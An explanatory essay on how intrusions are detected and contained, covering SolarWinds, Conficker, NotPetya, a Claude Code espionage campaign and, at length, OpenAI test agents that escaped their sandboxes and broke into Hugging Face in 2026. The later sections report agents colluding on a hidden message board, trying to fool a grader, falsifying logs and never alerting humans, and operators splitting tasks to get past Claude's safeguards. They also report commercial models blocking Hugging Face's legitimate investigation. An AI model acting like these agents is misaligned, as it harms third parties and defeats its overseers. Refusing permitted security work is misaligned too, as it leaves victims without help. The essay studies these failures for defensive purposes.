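The Justice Department's case makes FireEye's discovery look less like a triumph of the private sector. Mandiant, Microsoft and SolarWinds had all had a chance to investigate the same backdoor in the summer, and SolarWinds had received two reports of trouble with Orion in less than five months. Each report could have had an innocent explanation or come from an ordinary attack on a single server. FireEye knew that someone had broken in, so it had a reason to keep looking after the obvious explanations failed.

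Senators asked whether the government, with its multibillion-dollar cybersecurity operation, would have found the intruders on its own. Marco Rubio thought that without outside help, they might still have been at work. Mandia believed someone would have caught them eventually, because the officials he briefed weren't surprised and had already sensed that something was wrong on some networks. The Justice Department's experience supports him on that point, but it also shows how long a suspicion can remain unresolved.

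### Why intruders are hard to notice

After entering through the backdoor, the intruders stole passwords and digital keys and logged in as employees. Many people were working from home because of the pandemic, so unusual logins were less conspicuous. The intruders also avoided taking more access than they needed. Mandia compared them to hotel burglars who took only the key to room 404 when they could have taken the master key. On FireEye's network, they might be active for three hours one day and then do nothing for a week.

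Security software can flag unusual logins, but most of the logins it flags are innocent. Suppose a large organization has a million logins a day, one of them by an intruder, and its software flags 99% of intruders' logins and only 0.1% of innocent ones. Even software this accurate produces about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. If the staff have time to investigate 100 alerts a day and choose them at random, they have roughly a 10% chance of catching the intruder on a day when the intruder logs in. On average, an intruder who logs in daily goes undetected for about ten days, and one who logs in weekly for about ten weeks.

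In this example, the defender can halve the wait by hiring twice as many investigators, but the intruder can restore it by logging in half as often, with the only drawback that the intrusion takes longer. Real investigators don't choose alerts at random, and FireEye's staff had far more experience than most. But the example shows why it is hard to catch a patient intruder just by spending more.

The intruders also made it hard for victims to help one another. They used different internet addresses for each target, so when FireEye asked Microsoft and the intelligence agencies about the addresses it had found, nobody had seen them. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that only the attacker knew everything that had happened and everyone else knew only "slices" of it.

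Some of the obstacles came from the defenders' own side. The intruders worked from servers inside the United States, where the National Security Agency is not allowed to monitor networks. Microsoft's contracts with federal agencies barred it from telling one part of the government that another was under attack, so it had to ask each agency to pass on the news. FireEye disclosed its breach although its lawyers had found no legal duty to do so at that point, and Mandia said fear of lawsuits keeps many companies quiet. When Microsoft phoned some customers to warn them of an attack, they assumed the call was a scam and hung up.

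These problems resemble the failures to share information before September 11, despite the twenty years of reform that followed. GAO found that sharing information among agencies was still slow and difficult during the response to SolarWinds, and that some agencies hadn't kept the evidence investigators needed. Most of the witnesses argued for a central place to report intrusions, and it would help. It might have brought together reports of the Justice Department's strange traffic and the attack Palo Alto Networks blocked, though two reports among thousands would not necessarily have stood out.

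Senator Ron Wyden thought the witnesses were exaggerating how hard the intruders were to stop. Orion didn't need the internet to do its job, and the backdoor was harmless if it couldn't contact its makers. The tax agency had installed Orion on a server without internet access and escaped the intrusion. Wyden asked why other agencies hadn't done the same, or at least blocked unnecessary connections with a firewall. Mandia replied that his company tests clients' defenses by simulating more than 600 attacks a year, and no firewall had ever stopped one.

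Wyden was right about this backdoor, since SolarWinds later confirmed that servers without internet access were safe from it. But Mandia was also right that the same intruders would have looked for another way in, as they did with victims who had no connection to SolarWinds. Cutting off the servers would still have been worthwhile, because it takes little effort and would have made the operation slower and harder.

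### How small the intruder was

Smith told the senators that Microsoft's engineers had estimated the work behind the intrusions and concluded that at least 1,000 skilled engineers had taken part. He couldn't think of a larger operation of its kind. The estimate is rough, and companies that have failed to stop an attacker have an interest in describing the attacker as formidable. But nobody at the hearing doubted that the attacker was a state with a large professional staff.

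Russia's intelligence service was therefore a small actor only in some respects. Its team was tiny compared with all the people who defend American networks, and it left few traces in any one network. But those defenders worked for thousands of separate organizations, and the intruders could choose their targets one at a time. Even FireEye, whose business is investigating intrusions, put only about 100 people on the case. Most victims had far fewer to spare, and FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, argued that ordinary companies shouldn't have to defend themselves against a foreign intelligence service.

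The intruders mostly took emails, documents and software. They lost their backdoor but kept the secrets they had stolen. Mandia said it would have been easier for them to delete everything than to steal so selectively. Smith pointed to NotPetya, a destructive worm that another part of the Russian government had spread through a Ukrainian software update in 2017. The damage was limited because the intruders wanted information, and a rogue that wanted destruction would have had nine months to cause it.

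### How long intruders stay now

Mandiant, now part of Google, publishes yearly figures on dwell time, which is how long an intruder goes undetected. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the median at 14 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The long-run trend is still strongly downward, as Briefly's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives a median of 146 days for 2015. Organizations detected the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. The others mostly learned of it from an outsider or from the intruder.

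The median time to notice espionage was 122 days, almost nine times the overall median. Some spies stayed for nearly 400 days by hiding in routers and similar equipment, which can't run ordinary security software. Many organizations delete their activity records after 90 days, so when they find such an intruder, they can't tell how the intruder got in or what the intruder did at first.

Criminals can be less patient. A ransomware gang, which locks up a victim's data and demands payment, has to reveal itself to get paid, and this probably accounts for part of the fall in dwell time since 2015. Criminals also move quickly once inside a network. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that in 2025 they took an average of 29 minutes to spread from the first machine they entered to a second, an interval known as breakout time. The fastest took 27 seconds. Kiteworks' *CrowdStrike Drops Its 2026 Global Threat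 Report* (2026) gives averages of 98 minutes for 2021 and 48 minutes for 2024, and mentions a case in which data theft began within four minutes.

Defenders who notice an intruder after two weeks are nearly always too late to confine it to one machine. Fourteen days is about 700 times as long as 29 minutes, though the exact ratio means little because the two figures come from different companies' cases, and one is a median and the other an average. Kutscher also found that the median time between one criminal group breaking in and another taking over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools in advance. He advises companies to treat even routine alerts as urgent. This would help, but someone has to be available to check them all, as the example of the million logins shows.

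Dwell-time statistics also omit intruders nobody has found. Russian spies were inside SolarWinds' network throughout 2019, but statistics compiled at the end of that year could not have included them. If defenders find half of all intruders within ten days and never find the rest, the median for the known cases will be at most ten days, however long the others stay. The true median is probably longer than the published one, particularly for spies, but nobody knows by how much.

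For the same reason, a rise in the median can be good news. If investigators learn to look inside routers, they'll find intruders who have been there for a year, and the median will go up. Mandiant (2026) attributes the latest increase largely to cases of this kind, though it regards them as a sign that some intruders are getting better at hiding. The increase could reflect both better detection and better hiding.

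### Intrusions carried out mostly by AI

CrowdStrike counted 89% more AI-enabled attacks in 2025 than in 2024. Most of these used AI as an aid, and Kutscher did not think AI was the direct cause of that year's breaches. The most striking exception was an espionage campaign that Anthropic described in November 2025. A group that Anthropic identified as Chinese and state-sponsored had used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers, against about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them.

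Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. It explored the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them, and sorted the stolen data by value. The human operators stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion, mainly to approve the next stage. They got around Claude's safeguards by dividing the attack into innocent-looking tasks and claiming to work for a security firm that was testing its clients' defenses. Claude sometimes invented passwords or reported public information as a secret discovery, which slowed the operators down because they had to check its results.

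Claude was working for people who had chosen the targets, unlike the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The campaign is therefore evidence about how AI changes the resources an intrusion requires, but not much evidence about what a misaligned AI would want. By Smith's estimate, Russia needed about ten engineers for every organization it hacked in 2020. If an AI can do most of that work, a much smaller group can attack as many targets at once, with fewer people to recruit, pay and keep quiet.

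How Anthropic caught the campaign is more encouraging. It noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, and over the next ten days it banned the accounts involved, warned the affected organizations and worked with the authorities. Each SolarWinds victim had seen only part of the operation, but Anthropic could see the attacks on many targets together because they all went through its model. An AI company can't see attacks this way when the attackers run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computers.

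## Two computer worms: Conficker and NotPetya

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer, so its author doesn't have to pick victims one at a time, as the spies behind the SolarWinds intrusion did. Conficker infected millions of computers starting in November 2008, but its author still had to send them instructions, which gave defenders months to organize. NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence released in June 2017, needed no instructions. At the shipping company Maersk, it did most of its damage within seven minutes.

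### How Conficker received its orders

On October 23, 2008, Microsoft released an emergency patch for a flaw that let attackers run programs on other people's Windows computers. Conficker, which exploited that flaw, appeared 29 days later. For most of November 20, about 3,000 infected computers an hour tried to break into the sensors of SRI, a research institute. By nine the next morning, the rate was 115,000 an hour. Researchers noticed the worm almost at once, but by late December it had infected more than a million machines.

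The main history of the response is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), which the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned. It draws on interviews with 15 of the defenders, who also reviewed the draft, so it is partly their assessment of their own work.

Conficker turned each infected computer into part of a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that one person can command. Defenders usually fought botnets by shutting down the few web addresses where the machines looked for orders. Conficker's author made this much harder by programming every copy of the worm to calculate the same new list of 250 random-looking addresses from each day's date. The worm tried these addresses every three hours. The author could calculate the list too, and needed to register only one address to leave instructions there. The worm accepted only instructions with the author's digital signature,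 so nobody else could easily take over the machines.

But researchers soon worked out the formula, so they could register the addresses first. They pointed the addresses at "sinkholes", servers that gave no orders and recorded which computers connected. The worm's author needed only one unregistered address, while the defenders had to take every address, every day, for as long as infected machines existed.

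The security firm FireEye had tried this in late 2008 against a spam botnet called Srizbi. It kept the spammers out for about two weeks, but then it could no longer afford to register the domains, and the spammers regained control.

### Who had to agree

By January 2009 a small company called Support Intelligence was registering 500 Conficker addresses a day at its own expense. Other companies had begun to contribute money, but the people involved could see that one small firm could not keep this up. Support Intelligence asked for help from ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) gives ICANN's account.

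Several of the defenders happened to be at the same conference in Atlanta on February 3, where they agreed on a plan. Three companies ran .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz, the five domains that the first version of the worm used, and all three joined. ICANN waived its registration fees, which nobody had ever asked it to do in an emergency. The second version also used China's .cn domain. The group worried that China might not cooperate, but the Chinese authorities agreed soon after a public holiday. On February 12, after the worm had been loose for 83 days, the defenders announced the Conficker Working Group. They had already registered every address the worm would use over the next ten days.

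Four days later, the worm's author released a new version that could receive updates without the addresses. Another version followed within weeks and would generate 50,000 addresses a day across 110 registries from April 1, according to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009). Most of these registries belonged to individual countries. The author only had to rewrite a program, while the defenders had less than three weeks to win over organizations in more than a hundred countries.

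ICANN had never tried to reach all the national registries in an emergency, and some of its contact details were wrong. Some registries wouldn't block an address without a court order, and because there was a new list every day, even a day's delay could be too long. A few said their national laws didn't allow what the group was asking, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. Still, the vast majority agreed to help.

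They also had to avoid harming bystanders, because the formula sometimes produced an address that somebody already owned. One belonged to Southwest Airlines, whose website faced traffic from millions of infected computers on March 13 until the airline redirected the address to a sinkhole. The group occasionally shut down a legitimate site by mistake and had to restore it.

As more organizations joined, the group found it harder to make decisions. By late March its mailing list had at least 300 people, and some members feared that the worm's author was reading it. The group split into smaller teams, which helped, but many people then lost sight of the overall effort. Most members were volunteers with other jobs, working nights and weekends, and nobody could order them to do anything. Several later thought that a paid staff of two to five people would have prevented some of the mistakes.

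The US government paid for SRI's analysis of the worm, but contributed little else. The government's computer emergency team joined the mailing list only in mid-March, and its members complained that officials took information without sharing any in return. Some researchers did not join because nobody had invited them.

The effort also took people away from other threats. The interviewer asked several members whether they could have handled two worms like Conficker at once. One said there was "no chance". Another thought this had already happened, and that Zeus, a program criminals used to steal banking passwords, had grown so large because "we were all working on Conficker".

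### What the working group achieved

The defenders blocked every address on April 1, and nothing happened. In March they had missed two or three addresses, which let the worm's author upgrade machines to the new version that eventually ran on nearly a million computers. If the defenders were covering about 500 addresses a day from mid-February to the end of March, they missed roughly one in 10,000. At the same error rate, a daily list of 50,000 would have about five gaps.

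Each gap would matter less, though, because a machine with the new version tried only 500 of the 50,000 addresses each day, so registering one available address would let the author reach only about 1% of those machines that day. The more serious problem was that the new version let infected machines pass updates directly to one another. On April 7 the author used this channel to install a spam program and fake antivirus software designed to frighten people into paying for it. The update, which removed itself on May 3, was the author's last known action as of the working group's report.

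So the defenders never fully controlled the machines with the new version. But they kept the author from reaching most of the millions of machines that still had the first two versions, which couldn't update one another in this way.

But one member of the group called the effort to clean those machines a "complete failure". A year after the outbreak, between five and thirteen million computers still had one of the first two versions, so the group had to keep blocking addresses indefinitely. Some national registries later said they would stop helping with the newer version, partly because of the cost. The encyclopedia article *Conficker worm* gives an estimate of 500,000 infections as late as 2019.

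It is hard to know how much the working group did to prevent a disaster. Nobody has publicly identified the worm's author, who didn't seem to try very hard after April and may have lost interest or been afraid of the publicity. But the author had twice rewritten the worm to get around the blocking, which would have been pointless if the blocking had not been working. Most likely, the group made the botnet much less useful and the author settled for a quick profit.

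### NotPetya's seven minutes

NotPetya's makers broke into the Ukrainian company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program, and used its updates to deliver the worm. Andrew Powell, who became Maersk's security chief a year after the attack, says in Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* that firms doing business in Ukraine more or less had to use M.E.Doc. Microsoft's *New ransomware, old techniques* (2017) reports that the program's updater launched the worm at about 10:30 GMT on June 27. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* reports that a US grand jury charged six Russian military intelligence officers in 2020.

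The worm was designed to destroy, although it displayed a ransom demand. It spread through a flaw in Windows and by stealing passwords from one computer's memory to log in to others. At the American drug company Merck, it infected 10,000 machines in 90 seconds, 20,000 in five minutes and more than 40,000 in all, according to the court opinion in PropertyCasualty360's *Merck cyberattack damages don't fall within policy exclusion for hostile/warlike action* (2023).

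Maersk, which carries about a fifth of the world's shipping containers, had an office in Odesa and used M.E.Doc there. Adam Banks, its technology chief at the time, said in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief* that the worm infected 55,000 user devices and 7,000 servers in seven minutes, and stopped only because it had run out of machines to infect. The same article elsewhere puts the company's total at only 6,200 servers, so the figures are approximate, but Powell also says that the worm did most of its damage in seven minutes.

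Maersk's *2017 Annual Report* says NotPetya reduced the company's profits by $250 million to $300 million. Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers, according to SecurityWeek's *Court Rules in Favor of Merck in $1.4 Billion Insurance Claim*. CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* cites estimates of the worldwide cost as high as $10 billion. The attackers couldn't confine the worm to Ukraine, and it also spread to Russia.

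### Why coordination came too late

Dwell time matters a lot in spying but hardly mattered here, because the destroyed machines made the worm obvious. Maersk's operations center noticed that some offices weren't coming online and that others were logging off. After ruling out holidays and bad weather, Banks ordered a complete shutdown of the network. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*, the shutdown took six to eight hours, at least fifty times as long as the infection. Only eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked.

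Suppose Merck had recognized the attack after 90 seconds and instantly warned every other company. Merck would already have lost 10,000 machines, and many of the others had received the same update. They would have had at most a few minutes to disconnect, which took Maersk hours. A warning could have saved firms that the worm had not yet reached, but only if they could act on it almost immediately.

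Address registries also had nothing to block in NotPetya's case. Conficker's machines had to contact the outside world for orders, which gave outsiders a place to intervene. NotPetya already contained its orders, and it apparently spread through companies' internal networks without using the open internet, according to MS-ISAC's *Cyber Alert* (2017), published the day after the attack.

### What patching could and could not do

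In March 2017, more than three months before the NotPetya attack, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that NotPetya used. Another worm, WannaCry, exploited the same flaw in May, so the danger was well known.

People had been slow to patch against Conficker as well. The security firm Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009, more than two months after its release. Many people never updated their machines, and some had counterfeit copies of Windows that were harder to update. The worm also got into hospital equipment. Owners save themselves a little trouble by putting off a patch, but if their machines are infected, they endanger other people's machines too.

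Maersk lost its network even though, according to Banks, it had installed the patch. The worm got around the patch with a stolen password. The day before the attack, an administrator had logged in to the M.E.Doc server to prepare for its move to the cloud, and left behind credentials that worked across the company's network. Conficker's second version had also gotten around a patch, by guessing weak passwords and copying itself onto USB drives.

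Banks thinks Maersk would have lost just 400 to 500 machines if it had given administrators their privileges only when needed and for a limited time. This is a guess he made while explaining what he had learned, but the reasoning is sound, because a worm that depends on stolen passwords can spread only where those passwords work. Dividing the network into separate sections would also have limited the damage by restricting where the worm could spread.

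### Recovery from one server

Maersk's most serious loss was its Active Directory, the database that records who may log in to a company's computers and what they may do. The company had many copies, but they were all online, so the worm destroyed them together. The copies protected Maersk against the failure of any one machine but not against an attack on all of them.

One copy survived because a power cut in Lagos had taken the server offline. (Banks and Powell both say Lagos, though the story is often told about Ghana.) A local administrator removed the drive, and Maersk's corporate jet flew it to Copenhagen. Restoring the directory still took nine days, but Banks thinks the drive saved as much as four weeks. The company's mainframes and Linux computers had also escaped, because the worm attacked only Windows.

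About 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM joined Maersk's staff of 2,000 to rebuild the network. Maersk couldn't buy enough USB sticks to send the new software to every office, so it sent the software over its partners' networks to their local offices, which copied it there. Shepherd reports in *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* that business fell by only about 20% while employees worked by hand. Ports let Maersk's cargo through without customs clearance for four weeks, on the understanding that Maersk would file the paperwork later. Coordination came too late to stop the worm, but it greatly helped the recovery. Banks believes people were willing to help because Maersk had been open about what had happened.

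Maersk took three months to recover fully. The attack and recovery cost $700 million before any lost revenue, Banks later estimated. That is more than twice the official figure but only about 2% of that year's revenue. Maersk could survive the loss of its computers because it still had its ships, ports and employees. Insurance was a slower remedy. Merck's insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war, and a New Jersey appeals court didn't reject that argument until 2023.

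### How fast a response has to be

The Conficker Working Group never caught up with the worm's spread. Conficker had infected more than a million computers before the group existed, and if it had destroyed computers as it spread, like NotPetya, the Atlanta meeting would have come two months too late. The defenders had time because Conficker's harm depended on instructions its author had yet to send, and they could block most of those. Coordination among many independent defenders can therefore work if they act before the harm occurs. When a worm destroys machines as it spreads, defenders have to act faster than it spreads, which people could not do against NotPetya. The damage then depends on what each victim did beforehand and how well it can rebuild.

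Automation can shorten the response time. After NotPetya, Maersk installed a system that disconnects a suspicious machine before anyone questions its owner. When a related worm, Bad Rabbit, infected an employee's computer in Russia, it reached no other Maersk device. Banks admits that Bad Rabbit was not identical to NotPetya. A system like this will also sometimes cut off people who have done nothing wrong. It is of little use if attackers bypass it, so Powell considers offline backups the best investment a company can make.

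## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, July 2026

Nobody told the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to attack anyone, whereas Conficker and NotPetya did what they were programmed to do. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and about 700 of the agents taking the test attacked Hugging Face to try to pass it. This is the closest real case to the one the containment claim describes, because the rogue actors were AI systems and the other side held nearly all the resources. OpenAI owned the computers the agents ran on, paid to run them, and could have switched them off at any time.

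An agent is a copy of a model that can run commands and take many steps without supervision. Each of these agents worked in a sandbox, a computer environment that was supposed to cut it off from the internet and other agents. Its task came from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into software through one particular weakness and retrieve some data as proof.

On August 26, 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. The same day, outside investigators published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators estimate that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never intended to release. The other 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, running without its usual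 safeguards against hacking.

### From a stray note to a public admission

The agents could install software from an internal server called Artifactory, which many of them shared. On May 12 an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began leaving notes too, and by May 26 some had found a way through the server to the internet. Around that time an OpenAI team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access, but the activity continued.

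On June 26, agents gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the server as a message board and a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

Late on July 4, the agents' heavy traffic crashed the server. While repairing it the next day, responders discovered that someone had taken it over. They replaced it, which also wiped the messages, and closed the holes they knew about. But the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know that the agents had a message board or understand why it mattered, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8 and had a new message board by the afternoon.

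The break-in at Hugging Face began at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, July 11, when an agent obtained private information from one of the company's servers. By 16:07 an agent was running its own commands there, and within another 13 hours the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They copied four private code repositories and some private data before Hugging Face shut them out on July 13. The agents had combined previously unknown software flaws with login details that people had left exposed online. At least 7% of the transcripts that investigators later examined show that some agents also learned to falsify the record of their own actions.

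Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Agents were still active inside OpenAI. Some of them, running a different model, found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of the server. On July 19 a monitoring tool raised the alarm again, and this time OpenAI began shutting down the tests.

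On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already canceled two of the credentials because its intruder had stolen them. This showed OpenAI that the two companies were investigating the same incident, as Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* also recounts. OpenAI told the public about the incident on July 21.

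The lags below use the times in OpenAI's report, all in UTC.

| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First note until OpenAI staff noticed the board | May 12 | about May 26 | 2 weeks |
| First note until the alert that ended the tests | May 12 | July 19 | 68 days |
| First alert that led responders to the board until the alert that ended the tests | June 27 | July 19 | 22 days |
| Break-in until Hugging Face cut off access | July 11, 04:38 | July 13 | 44 to 67 hours |
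| Break-in until OpenAI suspected its own agents | July 11 | July 20 | 9 days |
| Last alert until the shutdown began | July 19, 12:03 | July 19, 17:37 | 5.5 hours |

The range for Hugging Face runs from the last theft that OpenAI lists, at 00:54 on July 13, to the end of that day.

OpenAI's detection lag was 68 days, or much less if noticing something odd counts as detection. Staff saw the message board within about two weeks of the first note, and an alarm went off the day after agents took over the server. As with the warnings before September 11, people had the information but didn't see what it meant. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response", an admission Axios put in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

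Hugging Face had an easier judgment to make because no outsider should have been running commands on its servers. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be hacking, so a report that they were hacking sounded less alarming there. This probably helps explain why Hugging Face reacted within three days, while OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the attack.

### What the investigators had to work with

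Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behavior, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts included the agents' chains of thought, which are the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

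Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. The 1,200 figure comes from a simple text search and is probably close to right. The 700 figure depends on how an AI model classified the transcripts, as do most of the findings about the agents' motives.

That model was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models the investigators were studying. They had little choice but to use it, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. But it made mistakes that they took some time to catch, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no specific case of it lying to them, but they couldn't rule it out.

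The investigators' first 285 or so transcripts covered only about 30% of the agents' attack-related activity. The final set covers just over 90% of what the agents did on the board, and several of the main findings come from the last two days.

OpenAI also limited what the investigators could look into. It chose the dates, June 26 to July 13, and they agreed not to assess its safeguards, the extent of the security breach or its response. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential information before publication, but the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to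 have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes.

### How the agents divided the work

An agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 started the main board late on July 8, after seven hours of looking for a way to cheat on a task it had come to believe was impossible. Within three hours of its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By comparison, the Conficker defenders announced their working group 83 days after the worm appeared. The agents had already found the same server and faced the same problem, and they often understood very terse messages immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same model or similar ones. This supports the worry that copies can conspire with almost no time or effort.

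PHASEONE10841 was running out of its allotted computing time. When an agent with the same task and a larger allowance appeared the next morning, PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes. This successor, which the investigators call PHASEONE[big], became the main organizer. While active, it issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. It set hundreds of agents to work on different ways to fool the program that they thought would grade them.

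Some of this research required an agent to risk its own test result, so PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little computing time left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent still had plenty of time but thought it had already spoiled its chances, and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." The investigators found no agents free-riding on the others' work, which is a common problem when people cooperate.

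The attack on Hugging Face began as a side project. PHASEONE10841 thought the site might hold useful records of earlier tests, and other agents looked for a way in. When one found it and another confirmed it, participation rose from about 20% to more than 90% among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly. The agents soon split into what they called "lanes", each with its own job, while a few coordinated the rest.

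Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 joined apparently to get information about the grader or access to it, 89 to get solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 to help other agents. An agent could have more than one motive. The rush also looks a little like the surrenders in Afghanistan, since agents drew some confidence from one another. One gave the justification "task impossible, peers doing it".

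### How they got in each other's way

The agents used words such as HOLD, STOP and VETO to protect shared work. This sometimes worked. When the agent in charge of one file stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then took over. The first agent thanked the teammate when it returned. But another agent gave the board about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead. A third had told everyone to leave its files alone, but found that someone had overwritten them.

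Growth caused more problems. The list of messages became so long that agents invented private mailboxes, but the first mailbox never received a message. On July 13 one agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action nobody wanted. At least 19 agents then adopted digital signatures and sent 429 signed messages, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

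Agents also harmed themselves. An early volunteer tried to make its sandbox restart and never came back, and others warned against repeating the experiment. Later, an agent convinced others that a wave of restarts was coming, so they rushed their plans, but the restarts didn't come when predicted. Their most damaging mistake was probably overloading a server that too many of them were using. It crashed on July 4, which led OpenAI to lock them out for a few days.

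Coordination therefore took very little effort at first, much as it did for the Conficker Working Group. In both cases it took more effort as the group grew, but the agents never needed so much that it stopped the attack.

### An attack that gained them nothing

The agents didn't need to break into Hugging Face. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to get the correct answer to any ExploitGym task. They didn't submit these answers because they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that the grader would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that had used the wrong method. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so submitting the answers would have earned full marks.

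They also found nothing at Hugging Face that helped them fool the grader. PHASEONE[big] had thought the company's servers might be connected to the software it was supposed to attack, but they weren't, and it seems to have stopped pursuing them. The investigators didn't look closely at what the agents eventually submitted, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how they scored, but the obstacle that the attack was meant to defeat didn't exist.

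Hugging Face lost private data because the agents misunderstood how OpenAI was grading a test. A small group of AIs may therefore attack even when an attack would be irrational.

The defenders also had some luck. Around 01:30 on July 12, a large fraction of the agents on the board, including some of the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators suspect something outside the agents killed them, but don't know what. The remaining agents still stole source code early the next day. If the others had kept running, Hugging Face would have faced many more agents during the day or so before it cut off the agents' access.

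By the standards used for the earlier cases, the agents neither survived nor prevailed. OpenAI stopped all use of the research model by July 25 and locked its files away. The agents did some damage, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets. The damage was limited in large part because of the intruders' goals, as with the SolarWinds spies. One agent had credentials that would have let it delete some of Hugging Face's running machines, and decided not to.

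### The agents that refused, and the thousands that never knew

That agent chose not to delete or restart the machines because it thought doing so was unethical and outside its task, but it kept using its stolen access in other ways. Another agent saw what was happening, judged it malicious and took no part.

In the clearest case of obstruction, an agent had found a way to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board whether it could send a polite request. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get around security), and the first agent obeyed. The agent that objected appears, from its name, to be the same one that had found the way into Hugging Face, so it apparently objected to deceiving a person but not to breaking into servers.

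Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents that considered telling a human what was happening. They found between three and six, and none of them told one. Some thought reporting wasn't part of their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone but didn't look for one. One agent that found a private key in the logs called for urgent containment, but it addressed the call to the message board.

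These are examples, and the investigators give no total for refusals. Since more than 90% of the 533 agents joined, at most about 50 stayed out, and some may have been busy with other work. Nothing in the investigators' account suggests that any agent tried to stop the whole attack.

The attackers may have been a small share of the agents OpenAI launched. If it launched 20,000, for example, the 1,200 on the board were 6% of the total and the 700 attackers were 3.5%. But most of the other agents never saw the board, so they weren't a majority that resisted the attack or even declined to join it.

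They were also copies of the same models, and there is no reason to think that they had better values. They differed mainly in their tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to take part.

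No majority of aligned AIs was present, so the incident can't show whether one would have stopped the attackers. It does show what most agents did once they had the opportunity, but those agents were unrepresentative, because many had found the board while looking for a way to cheat. Experiments that put misaligned agents into larger groups test the question more directly.

### How Hugging Face fought back

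Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company caught the intruders with the help of a language model. The model was sorting through the company's security data, and several signals together revealed the break-in. The attack took place over a weekend. Afterward the company changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week, so part of the delay may have been because nobody was looking.

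Hugging Face then used AI agents to work out what the intruders had done. The agents read the whole log the intruders had left, which held more than 17,000 events, reconstructed the sequence of events and listed the credentials the intruders had touched. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds up the log's daily totals to 17,613. The agents took hours to do work that usually takes days.

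Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with leading commercial models, which meant sending them large numbers of real attack commands. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it could run on its own machines, which also meant that no stolen credentials had to leave the company. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) notes that an American company attacked by an American model got help from a Chinese model.

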